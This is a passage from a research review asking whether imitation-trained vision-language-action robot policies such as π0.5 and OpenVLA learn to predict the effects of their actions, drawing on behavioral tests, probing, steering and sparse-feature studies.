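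| Change | Does the usual motion still work? | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 96% | 93% |
| Reworded instruction | yes | 96% | 92% |
| Different-looking objects | usually | 87% | 77% |
| Objects exchange places | no | 27% | 1% |
| New task | no | 26% | 20% |

Chen and colleagues then ran π0.5 381 times on specially altered tasks and labeled each attempt by hand. The robot carried out the original task in 52% of attempts and some other task from its training in 15%. In 27%, it did what the altered task required, or nearly so. Another 4% had no coherent pattern. Familiar motions, including a few mixtures of two tasks, made up 69% of all attempts. That share rises to 87% after excluding two alterations under which the familiar motion could still be valid.

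When several parts of an instruction changed at once, the policy carried out a different trained task in 21 of 30 attempts. The new wording changed what the policy did, but only to another motion it had already learned, which did not satisfy the request.

When the target moved by 10 cm, π0.5 usually followed it, so its motions were not fixed recordings either. When the target swapped places with another object, the policy usually went to the target's old place and took the wrong object. Chen and colleagues also combined the two changes, placing the wrong object 10 cm from the target's old place. The policy followed the wrong object to its new position in all nine attempts. It seems to use vision to move towards whatever object is roughly where the target used to be. This replay is less rigid than the kind He and colleagues found in small diffusion policies, but neither kind requires the policy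 to predict the effects of its actions.

Chen and colleagues tested what determines the motion π0.5 produces. While the robot worked on one task, they replaced the representation that the action module reads with one computed from another task's opening image and instruction. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with none of 200 control attempts. It never completed the other task, which is unsurprising because the replacement also cut the action module off from the live camera images. The experiment shows that this representation influences which object the arm approaches, but not whether the policy represents what will happen when the arm gets there.

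Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the demonstrations, in which each instruction appears with a narrow range of motions. A policy can fit these data by using the instruction to select a motion, without learning how the motion should depend on the scene. They therefore add demonstrations in mirrored or shifted scenes, where the same instruction requires a different movement, and train on each original together with its counterpart. In a matched comparison using π0.5 with its language model frozen, average success rose from 36% to 59% when objects exchanged places, and from 21% to 28% on new tasks. On a real robot arm, they compared 400 demonstrations in one layout with 400 spread over four layouts. With the full method, success at unfamiliar positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40.

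When objects had swapped places, training on four times as many LIBERO demonstrations of the original kind barely changed the success rate in three groups of tasks and lowered it in the fourth. Every training instruction in the Spatial group names the same black bowl, and even with the remedy, the policy still picked up that bowl when the instruction named something else.

The remedy only adds more pairs of scenes and actions, and still trains on each pair with the ordinary imitation loss. Much of the failure therefore came from a poor mapping from scenes to actions, which cloning can improve if the demonstrations are varied enough. The failures are good evidence that the original policies weren't choosing these motions for their consequences, and the improvement is no evidence that the new policies are doing so.

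### A policy that follows displaced objects

*RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) shows how much varied data and better perception can help. Its policy has 0.21 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as π0.5, and trains on about 130,000 versions of LIBERO's demonstrations with objects and furniture in random places. A separate vision module gives the policy a list of the objects and their positions. When objects swap places, RageVLA succeeds 59% of the time on average, compared with 21% for π0.5 on the benchmark's leaderboard.

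Singh and Kanjilal tested whether a policy trained on so many layouts might still be replaying motions that happened to suit the test. They shuffled the list, giving each object the position of another, and left the camera images unchanged. On the Object tasks, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, even though the real objects were in LIBERO's original positions, where a memorized motion would have worked best. Removing the list made no difference in these layouts, so the images contained enough information to do the tasks. The policy therefore failed with the shuffled list because it acted on the false positions.

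Singh and Kanjilal also moved the target object by increasing distances along each axis of the table and ran π0.5 in the same scenes. Each figure comes from 200 attempts.

| Distance | RageVLA, x axis | π0.5, x axis | RageVLA, y axis | π0.5, y axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 98.0% | 91.0% | 99.5% | 92.0% |
| 14 cm | 88.0% | 59.5% | 94.0% | 61.0% |
| 21 cm | 90.5% | 39.5% | 83.5% | 18.5% |
| 28 cm | 86.5% | 10.5% | 49.5% | 7.0% |
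| 35 cm | 44.5% | 0% | 26.0% | 0% |

Half of the attempts at 35 cm were impossible, for example because the object was out of reach or the basket was no longer on the table. RageVLA succeeded on 83% of the feasible attempts along x and 52% of those along y, while π0.5 still succeeded on none. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the object list, because π0.5 had trained only on the original demonstrations.

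RageVLA is clearly not replaying fixed paths, but the way its training data was generated suggests a simpler explanation for its behavior than a forward model. Singh and Kanjilal cut each human demonstration into phases and computed how the gripper moved relative to the object involved. They then reproduced that relative motion with the object in new positions. For example, if the gripper had approached a carton from 5 cm above its center, it did the same at the carton's new position. They ran each new demonstration in a simulator and discarded the failures.

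The trained policy could follow the same rule by locating the object and repeating the usual approach around it. This would be a lookup policy in coordinates centered on the object. It would be enough to pass the displacement test, because a carton responds to a given grasp in much the same way wherever it stands. A test of whether a policy knows how objects respond has to change how the object responds.

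### Whether policies represent weight

*Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) looked for information about weight in the activations of seven VLAs before testing whether policies adapt to heavier objects. Each VLA received an image from early in a recorded manipulation and an instruction such as "pick up the mug". The recordings came from two real-robot datasets, one with 200 objects and the other with 88. GPT-4.1 supplied twelve properties for each object, including its weight, size, fragility, material and price. A linear probe then predicted which of two objects was heavier, using pairs of objects that were not in its training data.

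All twelve properties could be decoded with above-chance accuracy. For most of them, Xu got the best results from the part of the network that processes the object's name. Probes there picked the heavier of two objects about 69% of the time, which is 0.19 above chance. On the same kind of two-way choice, probes for price and for how much sound an object makes scored 0.30 and 0.31 above chance, so weight seems harder to read out than some less physical properties. Accuracy for the object's category, such as food or tool, was 0.41 above chance, but that score isn't directly comparable with the others, because a choice among many categories can exceed chance by more than the 0.50 possible in a choice between two objects.

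Much of this information was present before robot training. Xu ran the same probes on the vision-language models that the VLAs started from. Robot training lowered the accuracy for weight by 0.08 in the part that processes the object's name and raised it by 0.08 in the part that processes the main camera image. Xu also found that objects of similar weight produced somewhat similar activations overall, but properties such as material and usual location had a stronger influence, and robot training didn't make weight more prominent.

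The probes test for the usual weight of a kind of object, as GPT-4.1 judged it, which a network could learn from text alone. An object's weight is also not a consequence of an action. A forward model would combine the weight with a proposed lift to predict whether the object rises or slips, and the probes don't test for that. They show only that one input to this prediction is somewhat weakly available to the policy, which may or may not use it.

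### Making objects heavier

Xu next tested whether six of the VLAs used such information, in 23 LIBERO tasks. LIBERO gives every object the same low density, so a carton of milk weighs only 31.7 g. Xu raised this to 308.9 g and left the carton's shape unchanged. In 13 tasks with closed containers, only the instruction signaled the change, as in "pick up the full carton of milk". In the other ten, the instruction stayed the same, but coffee or soup was visible in an open mug or bowl. Each policy attempted each task 20 times per condition.

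With closed containers, every policy did worse at the "full" tasks, mostly because of the wording of the instructions. Success fell from 71% to 12% for SmolVLA, a small open-source model, and from 81% to 49% for OpenVLA. Instructions that said "carton of milk" or "empty carton of milk" lowered success nearly as much, with the weight unchanged. The "full" condition lowered success by at most 8 percentage points more than the "empty" condition for any policy. π0.5 stayed within 5 points of its original score throughout.

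Some policies showed clearer losses when the contents were visible. π0.5 fell from 90% to 77%, and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as a sequence of discrete tokens, fell from 93% to 74%. Xu did not test visible contents at the original weight, so some of this loss may come from the unfamiliar appearance.

Success rates can't show whether a policy adjusted its lift or succeeded without adjusting it. Xu therefore compared the first ten commands after the gripper began to close. People lift heavier objects later and more slowly, so a policy that takes weight into account might do the same. The ratio R is the average difference between lifts in the original and heavier conditions, divided by the average difference between repeated lifts within one condition. If R is 1, the heavier object changed the commands no more than repeating the task did. The table gives R for vertical movement.

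| Policy | Instruction says "full" | Contents visible |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| π0.5 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| π0-FAST | 1.03 | 1.33 |
| SmolVLA | 1.38 | 0.98 |
| VLA-JEPA | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| OpenVLA | 1.05 | 1.03 |

Three policies changed their lifts noticeably, but none of the changes tracked weight. SmolVLA lifted more slowly when the instruction included "full", but also when it included "empty" or just "carton of milk". π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA lifted faster when the contents were visible, the opposite of what people do. VLA-JEPA is trained to make predictions in a learned latent space as well as to imitate, but it did not respond sensibly to weight either.

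Xu concludes that VLAs represent physical properties weakly and do not reliably use them to adapt their motion. The experiment supports this for the cues it used. It is weaker evidence about forward models, because a policy could have one and still not treat "full" or a dark patch in a mug as a sign of weight. In LIBERO's demonstrations, weight depends only on an object's size, so any such association would have to come from pretraining. Even a policy that predicted the effects of weight perfectly could have kept its usual lift, which nearly always worked as well for a "full" container as for an "empty" one. Xu suggests that demonstrations tend to favor one motion for many objects, so a policy can imitate them without learning separate lifts.

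The measurement also excludes most responses to felt weight. For π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA, Xu used only attempts in which all ten commands came from the chunk the robot was already executing when it grasped the object. The network had produced these commands before the load could affect the arm. R therefore measures whether these policies anticipate weight from words and images, not whether they adapt after lifting an object.

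### Weight that only a lift can reveal

When neither the instruction nor the image indicates an object's weight, a robot has to handle the object to find out. *PhyDEX* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulated robot that throws objects into a container beyond its reach. The objects' mass varies between half and twice its normal value, independently of their appearance, and their friction and center of mass vary too. After training on successful throws, the three VLAs in the study, including GR00T-N1.7, succeeded in 0.2% to 2.4% of attempts.

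These failures are weak evidence about whether the policies learned dynamics. The policies grasped the object in only 21% of attempts, so most attempts failed before physics could matter much. Of the throws that followed, about 6% succeeded. The demonstrations also came from a planner that knew each object's mass and center of mass, so the policies were imitating choices based on information they lacked, the problem Ortega and colleagues described. When Vo and colleagues gave the policies the true properties, success roughly doubled on the easiest version of the task, which suggests that missing information contributed to the failures. But a policy could improve this way by learning which throw to use for each mass, without predicting where the object would land.

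The controller that drives the motors can also be responsible for a robot's success with a changed weight. *Multimodal Interaction Estimation for Contact-Aware Adaptive Impedance Control* (2026) describes a test in which an imitation-trained pouring policy had to carry an unexpected load of 0.85 kg. The robot failed in all three attempts with a soft low-level controller and in two of three with a stiff one. With a controller that adjusted to the load, the same policy succeeded every time. If the controller compensates for the weight, the policy can keep issuing the same target positions without a forward model of the load.

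A fairer test lets the policy infer the weight and then act on it. *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (Kajitsuka, Murooka and Kanehiro, 2026) uses identical-looking objects with different centers of mass. In one simulated task, the robot has to lift a bar and hold it level. In the demonstrations, operators first grasped the middle. If the bar tilted, they put it down and grasped it again nearer the heavy end. The paper's ordinary diffusion policy receives only the last fifth of a second of observations, so once the bar is back on the table, it has no information about which end is heavy. It could therefore fail even if it had learned an excellent forward model.

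Kajitsuka and colleagues gave an imitation-trained policy both a memory and a separate forward model. They trained the forward model on the same demonstrations as the policy to predict the next observations from the robot's actions and a short code for the object's physical properties. During a task, the robot compares these predictions with what it observes and adjusts the code to reduce the error. The policy receives the code as an extra input, so its next grasp can depend on how the bar tilted a few seconds earlier.

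Their experiments suggest that this improves success, both in simulation and on a real robot. *VTLA-RL* (2026) also reports better adaptation to different loads, from a policy that receives a history of touch readings and practices with varied masses. We can't tell from either result whether an ordinary cloned policy lacks a forward model or has one but lacks the memory to use it. In Kajitsuka and colleagues' simulations, success stayed at around 30% when the center of mass was somewhere the demonstrations had not covered, even though the robot had an explicit forward model that helped to guide its actions. A cloned policy that fails with an unfamiliar weight may therefore still have a forward model, but one that is too inaccurate, or too poorly connected to its actions, to help.

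## What can be read out of the activations of robot policies

A policy might predict that a heavy mug will slip but still lift it in the usual way, so its behavior would not reveal the prediction. Researchers therefore also examine the network's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the policy processes an image and an instruction. A probe estimates a chosen quantity from these numbers.

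To probe for the height of a mug, for example, a researcher runs a trained policy on a few thousand recorded images, saves the activations z of one layer together with the mug's true height y, and fits

ŷ = w·z + c,

choosing the weights w and the constant c to bring ŷ as close as possible to y. The policy's own weights stay fixed. The usual score is

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average),

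calculated on recordings that the probe did not train on. A probe that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

### What a high score can hide

A probe's high R² shows that the activations contain information about the quantity, but the reason can be uninteresting. A large probe can memorize its training examples, so researchers refit it with shuffled labels and check that the score drops sharply. The probe may also be computing the quantity itself, so a probe on the activations has to score higher than one on the raw inputs. Or the information may come from pretraining on web data, in which case a probe on the vision-language model from before robot training will score about as well.

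A probe can pass all these checks and still have learned a stand-in for the quantity. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe for the height of the object named in the instruction. If every training instruction names the red mug, the probe may have learned only the mug's height. The paper calls a quantity weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on ordinary held-out data, and strongly decodable if the same probe is still right after someone changes the relevant part of the input, here by naming a blue bowl instead. A quantity is steerable if shifting the activations along w changes the actions as a real change in the quantity would. Steerability is close to what it means for a policy to use a prediction in control.

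### State transitions in OpenVLA

In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) looked directly for knowledge of how the scene will change in OpenVLA's activations. They describe OpenVLA as trained by reinforcement learning, but it was trained by behavior cloning, which they count as a special case of reinforcement learning.

Their data were 400 LIBERO episodes, 100 from each group of tasks, with 66,931 steps in all. OpenVLA's vision encoder divides each camera image into patches and turns every patch into a vector. Averaging these vectors gives an embedding e_t of the scene at step t. The probes had to predict how the embedding would change over the next K steps,

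e_{t+K} − e_t,

from the activations at step t, for K = 1, 3, 10 and 30. Predicting e_{t+K} itself would have been too easy, since a scene barely changes in one step. Molinari and colleagues took activations from layers 7, 15, 22 and 30, averaged them in the same way, and trained both linear probes and small neural networks. The table gives the test R² of the best probe in each case.

| Task group | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 10 | K = 30 |
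|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

The baseline was a probe that received only the present embedding, e_t. Probes trained on the activations beat it in every task group and at every horizon, mostly by more than the statistical uncertainty. Molinari and colleagues also ran permutation tests on the 123 probes that had a positive R², shuffling the targets 100 times for each. No probe predicted the shuffled targets. The early and middle layers gave the best results, and small neural network probes were never significantly better than linear ones.

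Activations outperformed embeddings less consistently in an early checkpoint of OpenVLA, where the embeddings sometimes did better. Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA develops a world model as training progresses.

### Why this may be on-policy prediction

These probes receive the activations but no candidate action, so they can't predict different outcomes for a grasp and a shove. Each state in the data comes with one action and one outcome, and a probe can score well by learning what usually happens next.

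The paper's theory has the same restriction. It treats the scene as a system e_{t+1} = F(e_t), with the policy held fixed. F does not take an action as input, so it corresponds to on-policy prediction, P(s' | s), rather than to P(s' | s, a).

OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so at K = 30 the change in the scene depends on 29 actions it has not yet chosen. A probe that explains at least half of the variation at that horizon is predicting where the episode is heading. At K = 1, where the current action matters most, the probes explain only 9% to 18% of the variation, though Molinari and colleagues point out that noise dominates such small changes.

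A probe on a policy's activations can also beat the embedding baseline when the policy hasn't learned what its actions will do. The cart's demonstrator always follows u = −0.5x, which brings the cart to the mark in one step, so its position changes by −x in both World 1 and World 2. If the average brightness of the camera image reveals how far the cart is from the mark but not on which side, a probe that receives only the brightness can't distinguish a move to the left from a move to the right. Its best prediction is therefore no change, and its R² is 0. But the clone has to represent x to act, and a probe on its activations can multiply x by −1 and get an R² of 1. This result would pass any permutation test, although the clone has no information about what u = 1 would do.

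OpenVLA's embedding baseline could be weak for a similar reason. Averaging over patches discards much of the information about where things are, but the network's layers combine information from different patches before the averaging. The activations may therefore outperform the embedding because they summarize the present scene better. They probably also contain the action the policy is about to take. For the cart, doubling the clone's command gives the exact change in position in both worlds. The baseline also received less information than most of the winning probes. In 12 of the 16 cases in the table, the winner was a "joint" probe, which apparently received both the activations and the embedding.

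The results for fine-tuned models fit poorly with the claim that the policy learns a world model. Fine-tuning OpenVLA on LIBERO trains it on these same tasks, so if competence depended on the decoded predictions, the activations' advantage might be expected to grow, but it shrank. Molinari and colleagues take this as a sign that varied pretraining matters more than training on a narrow set of tasks.

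### Controls that would tell the two apart

One remedy is to hold the state fixed and vary the action. In a simulator, an experimenter can reset the cart to x = 1 before trying each of u = −0.5, 0 and 1. In World 1, these actions change the cart's position by −1, 0 and 2. A readout that depends only on the state gives the same prediction for all three actions, so it can't match all three changes.

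The probe then also needs the candidate action as input, but a probe that sees many examples of u and the resulting movement can learn for itself that one unit of action moves the cart by 2. The test therefore needs effects that the probe could not have learned from its own training data. For example, the probe could train on pushes of boxes and bottles, then predict which pushes will tip mugs over and which will slide them. If it predicted this better from the policy's activations than from the raw images and instruction, with the same candidate actions in both cases, the policy would be providing information about the effects of pushing.

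Running the same probe on the vision-language model before its robot training would show where that knowledge came from. If the probe did equally well there, the policy would still have the knowledge but would not have learned it by imitation. OpenVLA's early checkpoint can't be used for this comparison because it had already been trained on robot data.

The remaining step is to edit the decoded prediction and see whether the action changes to match. Molinari and colleagues tried no interventions, because averaging over patches left no way to write a changed prediction back into the network. They propose using their probes to inspect an action's expected consequences and veto the action if necessary. If the probes had learned only the usual outcomes, they would be least reliable when a policy was about to do something unusual, which is when a veto would matter most.

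### Task progress

Bhardwaj and colleagues probed a newer policy, π0.5, for a simpler quantity, the share of the task's time that remains. They label step t of a successful demonstration that lasts T steps with

τ = 1 − t/T,

so τ falls from 1 to 0. They used a π0.5 that had been fine-tuned on VLABench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. A linear probe on the first layer of its language model reached an R² of 0.95.

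Probes could also decode progress from PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0.5 started from. They did substantially better on three versions of π0 and π0.5 that had trained on robot data, and about equally well on all three, including one that had not yet been fine-tuned on VLABench. Large-scale robot training thus made progress easier to decode. The OpenVLA study lacks such a comparison with the backbone, but this one concerns a different quantity. Time remaining is a forecast about successful behavior, and much of it can be inferred from the present scene. A pear on the plate means that "put the pear onto the plate" is nearly done, whether or not the policy represents how pears respond to grippers.

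The first probe was also insensitive to the instruction. When Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced "pear" with "apple" and left the images alone, its estimates hardly changed. They then trained another probe, at layer 10, on data that included such swaps, and labeled every swapped example as showing no progress. The new probe distinguished the two instructions, but its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33. Since all the swapped examples had the same label, it may have learned only to detect a mismatch between the instruction and what the robot was doing.

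Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted the first layer's activations so that the probe showed 20% more of the task as complete. Probes at later layers did not show this increase, and the resulting actions did not resemble the demonstrator's actions at the later stage. They conclude that progress is decodable but not steerable. However, the experiment rules out only one direction in one layer, so the policy could be using progress in some other form.

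A follow-up, *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), uses such probes to detect failures. If successful attempts take 200 steps on average, half of the task should remain at step 100. If the probe still estimates that 0.8 of the task remains, that suggests the robot is stuck. Trained only on successes, this monitor scored 0.79 in simulation and 0.78 on real robots at telling failures from successes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The policy's activations thus reflect the lack of progress even while the policy keeps failing. This doesn't require the policy to predict anything, because the scene still looks like an early stage of the task and the monitor tracks the elapsed time.

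### What policies keep from the previous frame

A policy has to compare the scene before and after its last action to detect what that action did. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Present but Not Remembered*, tested whether policies that receive past images store anything about them that the present image doesn't already show. They studied two sizes of Octo, a small open-source policy that receives two frames at a time, and CronusVLA, a larger policy that receives a compressed summary of each past frame.

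Their method would be useful in other probing studies. They predicted the previous scene from the current frame alone, subtracted that prediction, and trained probes on the remainder.

| Policy | R² for the previous scene | R² for the part the current frame can't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Octo-Small | 0.389 | 0.019 |
| Octo-Base | 0.362 | 0.015 |
| CronusVLA | 0.142 | −0.011 |

The best result for Octo-Small, from 81 probe designs, was 0.019. Someone who looked only at the first column would have concluded that these policies have a memory. Applying the same subtraction to the scene after an action, instead of the scene before it, would make the OpenVLA test stricter.

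Liao and Cao also replaced the activations that represent the past frame with those from another episode and measured how much the action changed. In Octo-Small, blacking out the current frame increased the effect of this swap, but only up to about the fourth of the model's 12 layers. Blurring the current frame or hiding part of it had no significant effect. Restoring the true past frame did not repair the action after a blackout. CronusVLA used its history routinely and relied on it less when the current frame was black. Giving it another episode's history moved its action towards that episode's action.

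History therefore influences what these policies do, but the decoded content is a past scene, not the effect of an action. Liao and Cao accept that a policy might store something more abstract than an image, such as its intentions, which their probes would miss. They tested single recorded moments without running a robot, and consecutive frames in their recordings were usually very similar. Training on such data does little to make policies record what changed between frames.

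### Edits that change the movement

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained linear probes on the activations of four VLAs to decode the robot's state and its upcoming action. The probes decoded the gripper's position with an R² of 0.81 to 1.00, which is unsurprising for policies that receive the robot's pose as an input. A forward model would need this position as an input, just as it would need an object's weight, which Xu probed for. The upcoming action was harder to decode, especially on real-robot data.

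They then used probes to steer π0.5. If a probe reads ŷ and the experimenter wants at least y*, the smallest edit that achieves this is

(y* − ŷ) · w / ‖w‖²,

which they add to the activations whenever the reading is too low. They made the robot lift objects higher or lower in this way, usually without spoiling the task. They also changed how it grasped things and which objects it chose.

| Intended behavior | Unedited π0.5 | Edited π0.5 |
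|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base (simulation) | 28% | 73% |
| Grasp a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 74% |
| Put a banana, not a metal fork, in a blender | 52% | 100% |
| Put a glass bowl, not a plastic one, in an oven | 48% | 100% |

The blender and oven figures measure only which object the robot picked up. All these features concern what the policy is about to do. A robot that grasps the coffee mug by its rim dips a finger in the coffee, but the probe learned to distinguish rim grasps from handle grasps, not to detect that outcome. The height of a lift is closer to a predicted outcome, but the arm normally goes where the policy sends it, so a representation of the height is hard to tell apart from a representation of the command. Tipping or slipping would be a better outcome to test, because different objects tip under different commands.

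Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded π0.5's activations during one task. They then gave it a different scene and instruction, and replaced the activations in its action expert, the module that generates its actions, with the recorded ones. When the two tasks called for clearly different actions, the robot's movements were closer to those of the recorded task than to those of the new one 99.6% of the time. In a test on a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. With the recorded activations inserted, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 attempts, sometimes closing on empty air, while the unedited policy went to the object.

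Grant and colleagues infer that the policy contains movement programs tied to fixed coordinates. But they made these replacements in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, where any policy's command is probably nearly finished. Overwriting the activations there would make a policy repeat the old movement even if it had chosen its command by predicting the result. The experiment therefore shows that those layers encode a movement, but not how the earlier layers produced it. The effect was also weaker in other policies, at 52% in SmolVLA and 57% in a version of GR00T.

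### Sparse features

A probe can detect only the properties a researcher chooses to test for. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained without labels to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned collection. Researchers then examine when each feature is active. In 2026, Aiden Swann and colleagues applied this method to π0.5 and used statistics of each feature's activity to classify it as general, meaning that it recurs across many episodes, or memorized, meaning that it is specific to particular ones. Grant and colleagues report that strengthening some of the features on a real robot changed which object it chose.

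In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues instead looked for features whose activity changes at key moments in the gripper's path, such as a grasp or a release. They set one such feature to zero at a time and ran the policy on LIBERO. The table shows the average success rates for three of the sites they tested.

| Site of the edit | No edit | Event feature set to zero | Random active feature set to zero |
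|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

These features clearly matter, but the drops don't show what the features represent. In OpenVLA and in π0.5's action expert, removing a feature linked to one task harmed other tasks about as much, which suggests that many of these features serve movement in general. Gentler edits were more informative. Amplifying one feature by half made the robot lift a bowl 6 or 7 cm higher, depending on the task, and every attempt still succeeded. Two features had this effect, and one of them came from the random sample, not from the ranking by events. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find features for events that leave the gripper's path unchanged, such as an object slipping, but a search for knowledge of consequences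 would need to include such events.

*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports features that are selectively associated either with successful attempts or with failures it calls state hallucination. These features seem to concern how the policy represents the present state.

In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) looked for features about the future. They classified features as memorized, reactive (tied to the present observation or phase of the task) or predictive. Their classifier used statistics such as how many episodes activate a feature, how closely its direction matches the network's activations a few steps later, and how well it predicts upcoming actions. In the VLAs π0, π0.5 and X-VLA, only 0.3% to 1.2% of active features counted as predictive. In the part of π0.5 that processes images, 64% were memorized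 and 35% reactive.

A feature can be predictive in this sense without representing what an action causes. For example, a feature that becomes active shortly before each grasp would count as predictive even if it only marks the approach to an object. The low percentages are also not strong evidence that forward models are absent, because a network could represent consequences with a few features. Mai and colleagues describe their labels as weak, and their evidence as associative because they did not edit any features.

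### Actions the policy does not take

None of these studies decodes the outcomes of actions that the policy did not take, and Grant and colleagues mention no such study in their survey of earlier work on VLA activations. Such an experiment looks feasible, because many policies process candidate actions as they generate them. OpenVLA outputs each action as seven tokens, and an experimenter could force it to output the tokens for a shove towards the edge of the counter. π0.5's action expert receives a draft chunk as input at each of its ten steps, and the experimenter could replace that draft with the same shove. The experimenter could then test whether a probe can decode the mug's fall from the activations that follow.

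A positive result would need the controls for what the probe itself has learned. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because in training these networks almost never process an action that no demonstrator would take, and such an unusual input might disrupt any predictions they normally make. A fairer first test would use small departures from the demonstrations, such as a grasp a centimeter off center or a slightly hurried lift.

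## Comparison with networks trained by other methods

Some networks learn to predict without being trained to. Comparing their training with behavior cloning can suggest what leads a network to learn a forward model, and whether behavior cloning might also lead to one. Other imitation methods add prediction to the training loss, and robots trained this way often do better than those trained by behavior cloning alone.

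### Agents that rarely see the world

Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, made prediction useful to agents by hiding most of their observations. At each step, the agent's policy received the real observation with a fixed probability p. Otherwise it received the output of a second network, M, which took in the previous observation (real or generated) and the last action. The policy had no indication of whether an observation was real or generated. An optimizer adjusted both networks only to increase the agent's reward in the real task and never scored M's output against the real next observation.

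In one task, the agent had to move a cart so that a hanging pole swung upright and stayed there. It still succeeded when it saw only one frame in ten, and it succeeded about half the time when it saw one in twenty. To find out what M had learned, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside M and then ran them on the real task. When M came from agents that had seen about 3% to 5% of frames, many of the new policies could swing the real pole up and balance it briefly. Agents that saw more frames did not need M to solve the task, and in those agents M never learned the dynamics.

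A reactive robot policy is like the agents that received frequent observations, because it can see in the next image where a push has sent the mug. A robot executing a one-second action chunk gets no new images during that second, but producing the chunk requires at most on-policy prediction, as explained earlier.

Even the agents that received few observations learned only partial models. In a grid world with apples to collect and fires to avoid, a typical M predicted the next view reliably after moves down or to the right but not after other moves, and this was enough for the task. In a car-racing game, M's predictions tended to leave out the car's forward motion unless a turn was in view. The reason may be the same as in the example of the two carts. If the agent always follows u = −0.5x, M can output 0 after every command and be correct in both World 1 and World 2. An agent whose observations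 are hidden therefore needs to predict the effects of the actions it relies on, but not necessarily the effects of other actions.

The set-up also made a forward model easier to learn, because M received the action as an input and its output replaced the next observation. A cloned policy has no component like M. When Freeman and colleagues used a less suitable architecture for M in the grid world, the agents did almost as well, but M's outputs had no recognizable relation to the real next view.

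### Othello from lists of moves

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the list of moves so far, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The training has the same form as behavior cloning, though in the main version the recorded players chose legal moves at random. Small nonlinear probes could decode the contents of nearly every square from the network's activations. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the changed board.

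An Othello move flips the opposing discs it traps, so finding the present board from a list of moves requires working out what each move did. Like the agents with hidden frames, this network had to compute effects that were missing from its input. A robot policy, by contrast, receives the equivalent of the board in every image. The probes also decoded only the present board and did not test whether the network predicted the board that would follow each move it might choose.

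Keyon Vafa and colleagues questioned in 2025 how completely such networks represent even the present board. After they fine-tuned Othello models to output the board, the models often produced boards that were wrong but allowed the same next moves as the real one. The same move can flip different discs on two such boards, so a network that does not distinguish them can predict the legal moves perfectly and still be wrong about what a move would do. Fine-tuning tests which features a network readily uses to learn a new task, so this result does not prove that the full board was missing from the activations. But it fits the point of the two-cart example, that a network trained to output the next action needs only the distinctions that affect that action.

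### Plans in Sokoban agents

Agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban provide the best evidence that a network can learn to look ahead without a built-in model, although they see the whole board at every step. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned from rewards alone, with no training in prediction. Its network has a memory and performs three rounds of computation before each move.

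Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to decode, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes on the activations did far better than probes on the raw board. The decoded directions formed routes from boxes to targets, which grew over successive rounds of computation, both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate.

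Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's route by editing its activations. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent would normally take the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and added the direction that led along the long route to the activations at its start. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of the same size using untrained probes.

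| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Same, untrained probe | Route of a box | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Changing the agent's internal prediction of where a box will go makes the agent push it there, which is close to what "used in control" requires. The evidence about actions the agent does not take is weaker. The probes decode what the agent is going to do, which is a form of on-policy prediction. In some examples, the agent seems to draft a route, find that it is blocked and replace it, which would involve evaluating pushes it never makes. Bush and colleagues present these examples as qualitative evidence.

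An agent playing Sokoban has a strong reason to look ahead, because its reward depends on the whole level and a careless push can ruin the level many moves later. Behavior cloning provides no such reward, although copying a good player on unfamiliar levels might also be hard without some form of search. Bush and colleagues did not study cloned agents, but they report signs of planning in an agent with a ResNet, which has no recurrent computation, so a policy without memory might still be able to look ahead.

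### Predicting a future state before choosing an action

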